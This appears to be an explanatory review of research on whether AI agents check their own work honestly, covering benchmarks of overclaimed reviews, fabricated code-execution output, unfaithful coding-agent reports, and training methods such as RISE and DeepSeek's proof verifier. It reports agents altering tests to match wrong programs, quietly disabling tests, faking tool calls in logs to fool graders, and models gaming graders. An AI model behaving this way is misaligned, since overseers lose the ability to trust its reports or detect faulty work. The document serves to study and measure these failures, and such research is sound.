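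These rates don't show how often agents misreport ordinary work. The researchers made the tasks demanding partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against it. The classification seems stable, since Claude Opus 4.8 judged every incomplete run eight times and gave the same verdict each time for 91.1% of them, but this doesn't show that the verdicts were correct.

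### What is a passed test worth?

Agents that do test their work can still draw the wrong conclusion. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* separates three steps: starting a check, getting a reliable result from it, and recovering after it fails. Ten agents each attempted 89 command-line tasks three times. Three language models read each log and marked the point where the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the benchmark's official tests to find out whether the solution was right when the agent began checking it.

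Agents almost always started a check, even though their basic instructions did not tell them to verify their work. To count as checking, an agent had to obtain some outside evidence, for example by running the program or inspecting a file it had produced, rather than simply declare the task complete.

The verdicts were much less reliable. On average, the checks passed 90.3% of right solutions but exposed only 61.4% of wrong ones. A solution that passed was right just 51.5% of the time, compared with 31.9% for first solutions overall. A pass is therefore some evidence that a solution is right, but it falls far short of confirming it.

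| Model | First solution right | Wrong solutions exposed | Passed solutions that were right | Exposed errors repaired | Final solution right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 29.8% | 23.7% | 26.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6% | 48.9% | 55.8% | 67.9% | 77.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 67.3% | 71.2% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 64.2% | 75.5% | 78.7% |
| Average of ten models | 31.9% | 61.4% | 51.5% | 49.4% | 57.3% |

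The stronger agents exposed a smaller share of their own errors than the weakest one did, perhaps because the errors they do make are harder to notice. A pass from GPT-5.5 is still more reliable than one from Qwen3.5-9B, mainly because GPT-5.5 is right more often to begin with. The stronger agents are also much better at repairing the errors they find.

The figures for exposed errors cover only the first round of checks, so they understate how many errors the agents eventually catch. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose by 29 points between its first and final solutions. Fixing the errors exposed in the first round can account for only about 19 of those points. Most of the rest probably came from later checks and changes.

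The labels also contain some errors. On 20 logs that people had reviewed, the three language models were correct about 77 to 87% of the time. Their judgements affected which solution the researchers replayed, but not whether a solution counted as correct.

### Tests that repeat the program's mistake

The 249 failed submissions in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* show how a wrong program can pass tests. Six models wrote finite element programs, using one of two agent systems that let them run and revise their code. Three language models classified the weaknesses in each agent's testing, and a fourth settled the 145 cases where they disagreed. A submission could have several weaknesses.

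| Weakness | Share of failed submissions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests covered too few situations | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a program only on a regular cube, and it failed on a distorted shape |
| Tests checked only general properties | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 accepted a program partly because a matrix was symmetric |
| Tests and program shared an error or untested assumption | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used that reading in both |
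| Agent adjusted the test or its interpretation to fit the program | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched its wrong output |
| Agent changed the program after testing and didn't retest it | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna's last change made a quantity negative that can only grow from zero |

Kimi K3's misread parameter is the same kind of mistake as the overlooked booking fee. The agent's tests passed, but the benchmark rejected four of the program's five results. Someone reading only a log would see that the tests had passed, as the agent claimed, and would have no reason to doubt the program. To find the mistake, they would have to compare the tests' expected values with the original task.

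A log is more useful when an agent changes a program after testing it, because the log shows that the tests ran on an earlier version. Fourteen of the 15 cases occurred in the simpler of the two agent systems, which accepted a submission if the last code the agent ran had finished without an error, even if that code was not the submitted program.

The researchers also had a separate agent test the programs. This agent saw the task and could run the program but could not read its source code. With GPT-6 Astra writing the programs and Claude Fable 5.1 testing them, the estimated chance that three attempts at a task would all succeed was 88.8%. Working alone, without running any code, the two models reached 68.8% and 79.4%. The study did not test either model working alone with the ability to run code, so the gain can't be credited only to the separate tester.

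### Program runs that never happened

Sometimes a model reports a test that it could not have run. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested models on problems about the atmosphere. In the main version, the model wrote a short program, and the researchers' software ran it afterwards. In another version, the model worked out the answer in prose. The models could not run code themselves in either version, so any claim to have done so was false.

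The researchers searched the responses for claims that a program had run and returned a result. Two automated annotators classified the 26 matching responses, and two experts reviewed those labelled as fabricated. The experts confirmed that ten were fabricated. Eight came from the two sizes of ClimateGPT, a model specialised in climate science, and two came from Qwen-3.6-27B.

In one response, ClimateGPT-70B wrote a program and then added an invented Python session in which a nonexistent grading tool checked it. The session showed a result of 1,500,000, but when the researchers ran the program, it returned 0.000005, which was correct. The response therefore passed the benchmark even though its account of the test was false. In another response, the same model showed two sessions that both gave 0.05, but its program returned 0.2333, and the correct answer was 1.29.

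Qwen-3.6-27B made up a list of outputs and wrote that the code had produced them. The list was very close to the real output, but at least one number differed in the seventh digit. A reader could hardly have noticed the difference without running the program.

The audit shows that models sometimes claim to have run programs when they haven't, but it doesn't show how often. Ran and colleagues searched for particular wording, so they could have missed claims phrased differently, and they did not search the reasoning traces. They found no such false claims from the strongest models they examined, but this kind of search can't rule out that those models make them.

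In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce published an investigation of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3. Smyth and colleagues cite this investigation as evidence that models can claim actions they never took.

### False reports in everyday programming

Two studies of real programming sessions suggest that agents exaggerate what their work achieved more often than they claim work they didn't do. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 agents' reports against the session logs and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.2%).

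In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had retracted or corrected after a user objected, 69.3% overstated success, while only 3.8% misreported which actions the agent had taken. In one case, an agent did test a software plugin, but it used a stand-in for the real program, so the test couldn't show whether the plugin would start normally. After the test passed in 19 milliseconds, the agent assured the user that it would. The plugin froze as soon as the user tried it.

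The 3.8% may be too low because this set includes only claims that users challenged. Users quickly notice when a plugin freezes, but they may never notice that an agent skipped a test.

The second study, Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. The 2% figure is far lower than Yang and colleagues' 37.2%, but they used a much lower threshold and also counted minor errors, such as a report of 14 pending tasks when there were 10.

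Unfaithful claims in a report are easy to miss, even when the log is available. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra both and asked whether the report contained unfaithful claims, it found 59.7% of them. A version that checked each claim using the categories from their study found 87.0%, and 90.9% of its flags were correct. But the researchers built both this detector and the reference answers they scored it against, so the two may share some errors.

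### Why do agents report work they haven't done?

One possible explanation is that the model is imitating human writing. People's reports usually describe work they did, and a Python command in a tutorial is normally followed by its output. A model that imitates such text could write the output without running anything. The invented sessions from ClimateGPT fit this explanation well, although Ran and colleagues did not test it.

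Something similar may happen when agents review documents. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof to approve or reject. In some runs, the model approved the proof and described the faulty step in its correct form, as if it were summarising the standard argument instead of the one in the file. It also reported that it had checked every line. Imitation is a less obvious explanation for detailed false claims about coverage. For example, Claude Opus 5 said it had read all 221 files of the payments software and "not a sample", when it had opened 175.

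Another explanation is that training rewards the appearance of success. If a grader reads only the final report, an agent that claims a full review may score higher than one that admits a gap. A more careful grader may not solve the problem if the training tasks are so easy that the agent always completes the work it reports. The agent then gets the same reward whether it has learned to do the work or only to say that it has.

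The best evidence for this explanation comes from OpenAI, which attributed o3's false claims to graders rewarding attempts that only looked successful. Yang and colleagues mention a related case in which a model learning to simulate an agent's tools began adding assurances of success to the simulated results. This raised its scores from an AI judge without making the simulation more accurate.

OpenAI later trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues tested three GPT-5.6 models released after that change, and 93.6% of the models' incomplete reviews were still misleading. Perhaps honesty about impossible tasks doesn't carry over to tasks that are possible but tedious, or perhaps the reward was only part of the cause. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models, some with graders that check the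 log and some with graders that don't, which none of these studies did.

Agents losing track of what they have done is unlikely to explain most of the OverclaimBench results. The files for each task fitted within the amount of text that each proprietary model can take in at once, and agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. Losing count also can't explain why an agent that has opened one proof out of 240 would claim a full review. For the four open-weight models, however, the researchers could not rule out that limits on how much text the models can take in affected the results.

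Agents can also lose information when they delegate work to subagents, which are separate copies that report back. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. Smyth and colleagues ran six models with subagents either forbidden or required. Without subagents, the agents still gave misleading reports on 80.7% of their incomplete reviews, so delegation can't be the main cause. Requiring subagents raised this to 93.8%, but incomplete reviews became much rarer, so the share of all reviews with misleading reports fell from 46.0% to 30.5%.

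The remaining explanation is that some agents know their reports are false. Transluce found agents that reasoned they shouldn't disable tests, then quietly did so. They had considered the rule they broke, but they may not have meant to deceive anyone in their reports. The 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face provides stronger evidence of deliberate concealment. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluator METR, which found that agents expecting a grader to read their logs had tried out ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear signs of faked tool calls, so a log is good evidence only if the agent can't write to it.

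The agents in OverclaimBench could see the record of their actions when they wrote their reports, but they may not have consulted it. Their behaviour also varied from run to run. In another review of the payments software, Claude Opus 5 opened 167 files, slightly fewer than before, but reported that it had read about 100 in full and only searched the rest. It was evidently able to give an honest account, which would be unexpected if it followed a fixed policy of deception. Its reasoning might show why the two reports differed, but outside researchers can't read Claude's full traces.

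## Can models be trained to check reliably?

A reward for the final answer reinforces an empty check as strongly as a real one when the answer is right, as in the imagined attempts at the ticket problem. In *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with such a reward and found that it taught the model little about checking. On the problems that only the trained model could solve, verification, backtracking and other forms of self-reflection contributed very little to its success.

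The trained model also got about 29% of its training questions wrong in all four attempts. When the researchers told it only that its solution was wrong, it solved 7% of these questions. When they gave it step-by-step critiques, it solved 55%. Another model wrote the critiques and may have supplied mathematics that the first one lacked, so the result doesn't show that a model could learn to write such critiques of its own work. Several groups have tried to teach this skill by rewarding the check as well as the answer.

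### Rewarding a model's verdict on its own answer

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes SCoRe, an early method that trains a model to improve on its first attempt at a problem. On the MATH benchmark, the trained model's second attempts were 4.4 points more accurate than its first. Training raised the share of wrong answers that the model fixed from 9.5% to 14.5%, and reduced changes from right to wrong from 15.8% to 1.4%. The model therefore improved mostly by leaving right answers alone. It may partly have become more reluctant to change any answer, but that alone would not have increased the number of fixes.

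In *Trust, But Verify*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for judging its own solutions correctly. (This is a third group led by a Liu, separate from those that studied R1-Zero and the word "wait".) In their method, RISE, the model first solves a problem, and a program gives the solution 1 if the answer is right, −0.5 if it is wrong and −1 if it is in the wrong format. The model is then shown the problem and its solution and has to predict the program's score. It earns a reward for a correct prediction, so it misses that reward if it approves a wrong solution.

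The researchers trained three small Qwen2.5 models with and without this second task. For the largest, with 7 billion weights, the average accuracy of its verdicts was 69.2% with the task and 46.6% without it. A model that solves few problems can be right about most of its answers by always calling them wrong, so the last column of the table gives a baseline for each benchmark, the best score possible from always giving the same verdict.

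| Benchmark | Problems solved with RISE | Correct verdicts: ordinary training | Correct verdicts: RISE | Same verdict every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 74.8% | 75.9% | 83.8% | 74.8% ("right") |
| AMC 2023 | 55.9% | 56.5% | 72.5% | 55.9% ("right") |
| OlympiadBench | 36.7% | 41.6% | 65.9% | 63.3% ("wrong") |
| Minerva Math | 34.6% | 37.3% | 48.6% | 65.4% ("wrong") |
| AIME 2024 | 12.5% | 21.7% | 75.0% | 87.5% ("wrong") |

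The model with ordinary training solved 41.7% of the problems on average, so it would have scored 41.7% as a checker by approving every answer. Its actual verdicts were only slightly more accurate. RISE made the model clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones on MATH500 and AMC. On AIME, however, the rise in checking accuracy from 21.7% to 75.0% is not evidence of better judgement, because calling every answer wrong would have scored up to 87.5%. The same applies to the smallest model's average, which rose from 26.8% to 74.5%, because it solved 24.4% of the problems and could have scored as much as 75.6% by calling every answer wrong.

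Better verdicts hardly improved the solutions. Compared with ordinary training, RISE raised the three models' average accuracy on the problems by 0.4 to 1.2 points. The share of responses containing words such as "verify" and "recheck" rose by only about 1 percentage point for the two larger models and by almost nothing for the smallest. Responses with these words ended in a right answer more often than before, by 1.7 to 6.5 points, but this doesn't show that the checks in them caught any errors.

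One pair of responses does show a better check. The problem asks for the smallest multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. The model with ordinary training answered 222 and checked only that it is divisible by 2 and by 3, though a multiple of 30 must also be divisible by 5. The RISE model answered 2220 and checked that the number ends in 0 and that its digits add up to a multiple of 3. This check would have ruled out 222 because it doesn't end in 0.

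Whose errors the models practised on also mattered. When Liu and colleagues took the solutions for the verdict task from a finished model instead of the model in training, problem-solving stayed about the same, but the verdicts became much less accurate. In the SCoRe paper's programming tests, supervised fine-tuning on pairs of attempts made a model good at repairing faulty programs it was given, but worse at correcting its own. These results support Wu and colleagues' suggestion that models learn to correct themselves best by practising on their own mistakes.

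### A grader for proofs, and a grader for the grader

RISE needs problems with a known answer, but a proof has no final number to compare with an answer key. A solution can also reach the right number through faulty reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) therefore trained a model to grade proofs. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions scored 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof scored 0.

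The grading model, which the researchers call the verifier, reads a proof, lists its faults and predicts the score. If the mathematicians' score is s and the verifier's is s′, the reward is

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

A verifier can earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the correct score of 0 and justifying it with a fault that doesn't exist. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) reports an example of this problem from a different task, in which models had to notice that an answer cited an outdated technical standard. In a pilot where Gemini saw only the citation, it objected to all 24 faulty answers but gave the right reason for only 11.

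To close the loophole, the DeepSeek researchers trained a second grader, the meta-verifier. It reads the verifier's report and judges whether the reported faults are real and justify the score. The verifier's reward then became the product of three terms:

R_V = R_format · R_score · R_meta

R_format is 1 if the report follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. The verifier now gets no reward for a correct score based entirely on invented faults. The average quality of its reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were no less accurate. However, the meta-verifier itself measured that quality, so some of the gain could come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier accepts.

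The meta-verifier doesn't penalise missed faults. Its instructions are to accept a report that finds no faults even if the proof contains obvious errors. The verifier loses reward for such a report only through R_score, which depends on whether someone else noticed the error.

### When admitting a flaw pays

The researchers next trained a model to write proofs. At first, when it had to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore rewarded both parts:

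R = R_format · (0.76 · R_Y + 0.24 · R_Z)

R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_Z is the reward for the self-assessment and, like the reward for the verifier's own reports, equals R_score multiplied by R_meta.

Suppose a model is asked to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n. It writes n = 2k, obtains n² + n = 2(2k² + k), and concludes that the result is always even. The algebra is right, but the proof covers only even n. The table shows the rewards for this proof, assuming the verifier gives it a score of 0, as well as for a proof with a minor gap and a complete proof.

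| Verifier's score | Model's self-assessment | Reward for proof | Reward for self-assessment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1: "complete and rigorous" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0: names an invented fault | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0: "odd n is missing" | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1: "complete and rigorous" | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5: names the real gap | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1: "complete and rigorous" | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

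If the model can't repair the proof, it earns 0.24 for reporting the flaw and nothing for claiming success. If it can add the odd case, it earns the full reward, so finding a flaw before finishing is worth much more than reporting it afterwards.

The formula doesn't reward a model for expressing uncertainty accurately. Let p be the chance that the verifier will score a proof 1 rather than 0. Claiming success then earns 0.24p on average for the self-assessment, while admitting failure earns at most 0.24(1 − p). Claiming success earns more whenever p is above one half, so a model that is only 60% sure of its proof does best by calling it complete and rigorous.

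The reward also depends on which flaws the verifier can detect. As the proofs improved, the researchers needed scores for new and harder ones, and in the last two rounds of training they generated these scores automatically. They ran the verifier many times on each proof and used the meta-verifier to confirm the faults it reported. If no run produced a confirmed fault, the proof received a score of 1. A flawed proof would therefore enter the training data as correct if the verifier missed its flaws every time. The researchers report that the automatic scores agreed well with experts' judgements, but give no error rates.

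### What did the proof model achieve?

For the hardest competition problems, the finished model wrote and graded its own proofs. It began with 64 proofs per problem and assessed each one 64 times. It then rewrote the best proofs in response to these assessments, until one proof passed all 64 assessments or the model had completed 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the highest-scoring proofs.

The model solved five of the six problems on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. It also reached gold level on the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, where it solved four problems and earned partial credit for a fifth. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

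These results show that a model's checking can guide a successful search, but they don't isolate the effect of rewarding self-assessment. Shao and colleagues offer more specific evidence from 31 olympiad-level problems. The model made 32 separate attempts at each problem and used its own scores to pick the best proof. These picks scored well above the average attempt, so its self-assessments distinguished better proofs from worse ones. But the verifier that scored the proofs for this comparison was the same one whose judgement the model had learned to predict.

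The expert grading is more independent. When the model did not fully solve a competition problem, it usually identified the real flaws in its proof, and the proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks. This suggests that the model could distinguish correct proofs from flawed ones, though there were only 24 problems.

### What could a reliable step checker do?

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, studied mathematically what a model could gain from a checker that judges each step. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, provided all the earlier steps are right. On its own, the model produces a correct solution about once in a million attempts. If a perfect checker rejects every wrong step and the model gets up to ten tries at each step, it succeeds about 98% of the time.

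The main result is that a program can learn a good enough checker from an expert's corrections. The combined system of model and checker either produces a solution or answers "I don't know". How often it produces a wrong solution depends on how often the checker approves a wrong step. Rejecting correct steps does less harm because the model can try again, and it usually leads to more "I don't know" answers.

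Forbidding wrong approvals entirely can make learning very slow. Suppose there are 1,024 candidate checkers and one of them is perfect. A program that may wrongly approve or wrongly reject steps can find a reliable checker after at most 10 mistakes. If it must never approve a wrong step, it may reject correct steps up to 1,023 times. If it may approve one wrong step, the maximum falls to 44 mistakes in total.

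The theory also gives a reason for training a checker on the results of its own decisions. If the checker rejects a correct step, the model may try something it would not otherwise have written, which may contain a new kind of error. Recordings of a perfect checker never include this situation. Balcan and colleagues construct a case in which a checker that learns only from such recordings approves many more wrong steps than one that learns interactively.

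All of this assumes that an expert can judge each step from the problem and the steps before it. The overlooked booking fee satisfies this assumption, because 12a + 7c = 405 doesn't follow from the wording of the problem. Other errors fit less well:

- **Missing cases.** In the proof about n² + n, every line of algebra is correct. A checker can object only to the conclusion, and to do so it has to consider what the whole proof left out. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) uses separate instructions for the two kinds of grading. Its general prompt tells the grader to deduct points for a missing case, while its step-by-step prompt asks only for the first incorrect or unjustified step.
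- **Steps that lead nowhere.** A model could rewrite a + c = 40 in twenty valid ways without getting closer to the answer. Balcan and colleagues acknowledge this, and their result about improving a model is most relevant where the expert judges progress as well as validity.
- **Errors that the model later corrects.** The theory rejects a trace at its first wrong step. A reasoning model that writes 115, notices the slip and changes it to 125 would fail, although its final solution is sound.

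### Do model judges assess the steps?

Both the theory and DeepSeek's method need a grader that responds to faulty reasoning. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) tested whether ordinary language models do this when they act as judges. The paper examined CoT-Pass@k. The older Pass@k measure counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts gives the right answer. CoT-Pass@k also requires a judge to approve the reasoning in that attempt, so that lucky guesses don't count.

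The researchers took 720 solutions with correct answers and made altered copies of each. One copy had a wrong number in the middle, and another had a wrong final answer after intact reasoning. In a third, they replaced the correct answer with the same wrong number wherever it appeared, so the reasoning seemed to support the wrong answer. The table shows how often three judges approved each version. One of the judges, R1-Distill-8B, was also used in the original CoT-Pass@k work.

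| Version | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-Distill-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| Wrong number in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Wrong final answer only | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Same wrong answer throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Altering the reasoning did not measurably change any judge's verdicts. Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning lowered approval by only 3 to 8 points. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 rejected most solutions with a wrong final answer, but they accepted more of them when the wrong number also appeared in the reasoning. A judge that followed the mathematics should have rejected those solutions at least as often.

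These judges pass reasoning with a wrong number in the middle about as often as they pass reasoning without one. The likelihood ratio from Bayes' rule is therefore about 1, so a pass provides little or no evidence that the reasoning is free of such errors.

Some of the altered numbers may have looked like typing errors, which a lenient judge could reasonably forgive, and the researchers did not check by hand whether later steps relied on them. But typing errors don't explain why two judges preferred a wrong answer that ran through the whole solution. All three judges were open-weight models, so the study doesn't show whether the strongest closed models would do better.

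In at least one test, a judge's verdicts depended on the reasoning as well as the final answer. Qwen3.6 approved 94.8% of the right-answer solutions written by newer models but only 61.6% of those written by older ones, though the study can't show which faults led to the rejections. For the newer models, the judge's approval added little to what the answers alone showed, because CoT-Pass@64 was on average only 4.1 points below Pass@64, compared with 19.7 points for the older ones.

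If developers used such a judge to reward reasoning, a sound solution and one with an error in a middle step would get the same reward, just as they do when only the final answer is rewarded. The effect could be worse on problems without an answer key, because a model could raise its reward by making its working agree with its answer, even if that answer is wrong.

Taşaltı and colleagues did not test DeepSeek's verifier, which differs from these judges in that it learned from expert scores and has to name specific faults. Their method would suit it well. Researchers could plant known errors in proofs that the verifier approves and measure how far approval falls. Taşaltı and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a judge publish results of this kind.

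### Tests and proof checkers

Checks outside the model avoid some of these problems. An ordinary test runs a program and compares the result with an expected one, but it covers only the inputs someone thought to try. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows by fixed rules, so confident wording or an answer that looks right has no effect on the result.

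Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The work built on existing tests from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs software on automatically generated inputs to find crashes. Such testing can try a vast number of inputs but not all of them, whereas Claude's proofs cover every input up to a set size. In the process, Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

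Nobody could read that much text, but a proof checker makes this unnecessary. People still need to read the statement that the proofs establish. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A library could meet this standard and still return wrong results. The proofs also apply only to 239 entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

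The ticket problem has the same gap. A proof checker would accept a proof that if a and c are whole numbers with a + c = 40 and 12a + 7c = 405, then a = 25 and c = 15. The theorem is true, but it doesn't answer the question if the takings include a booking fee. The checker can't detect this mistake because it has no access to the theatre's accounts.

This gap is less serious when people can easily judge the statement. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) presented a complete Lean proof of the theorem, which Claude had written in 11 days. The proof runs to 13 million lines and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems, but the main theorem fits on one line: no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A mathematician can quite easily compare that line with its Lean version.

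Software is harder to describe so briefly. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss a case in which Claude Opus 5.5 translated part of Anthropic's own software into Lean and proposed 16 bug fixes. They consider the bugs real and the method valuable, but point out that a proof applies only to the formal description of the software and the properties someone chose to prove. Their company, Runtime Verification, sells help with this work, but the point holds regardless. If one model writes the program, the description and the required properties, a single misunderstanding can affect all three, as it did when agents built their own mistakes into their tests.

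A formal proof can also differ from the written proof it is supposed to confirm. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up, and shows that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. A Lean proof still establishes the theorem it states, but when the two differ, it doesn't show that the written argument is correct.

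A developer can train a model by rewarding it whenever Lean accepts its proof, and a confident but empty check won't earn that reward. But if the model also translates the problem into Lean, it can earn the reward by changing the meaning to something easier to prove. Bastounis and colleagues warn that an AI system could very easily do this. Fixing the formal statement in advance prevents it, but someone then has to check that the statement matches the original problem.
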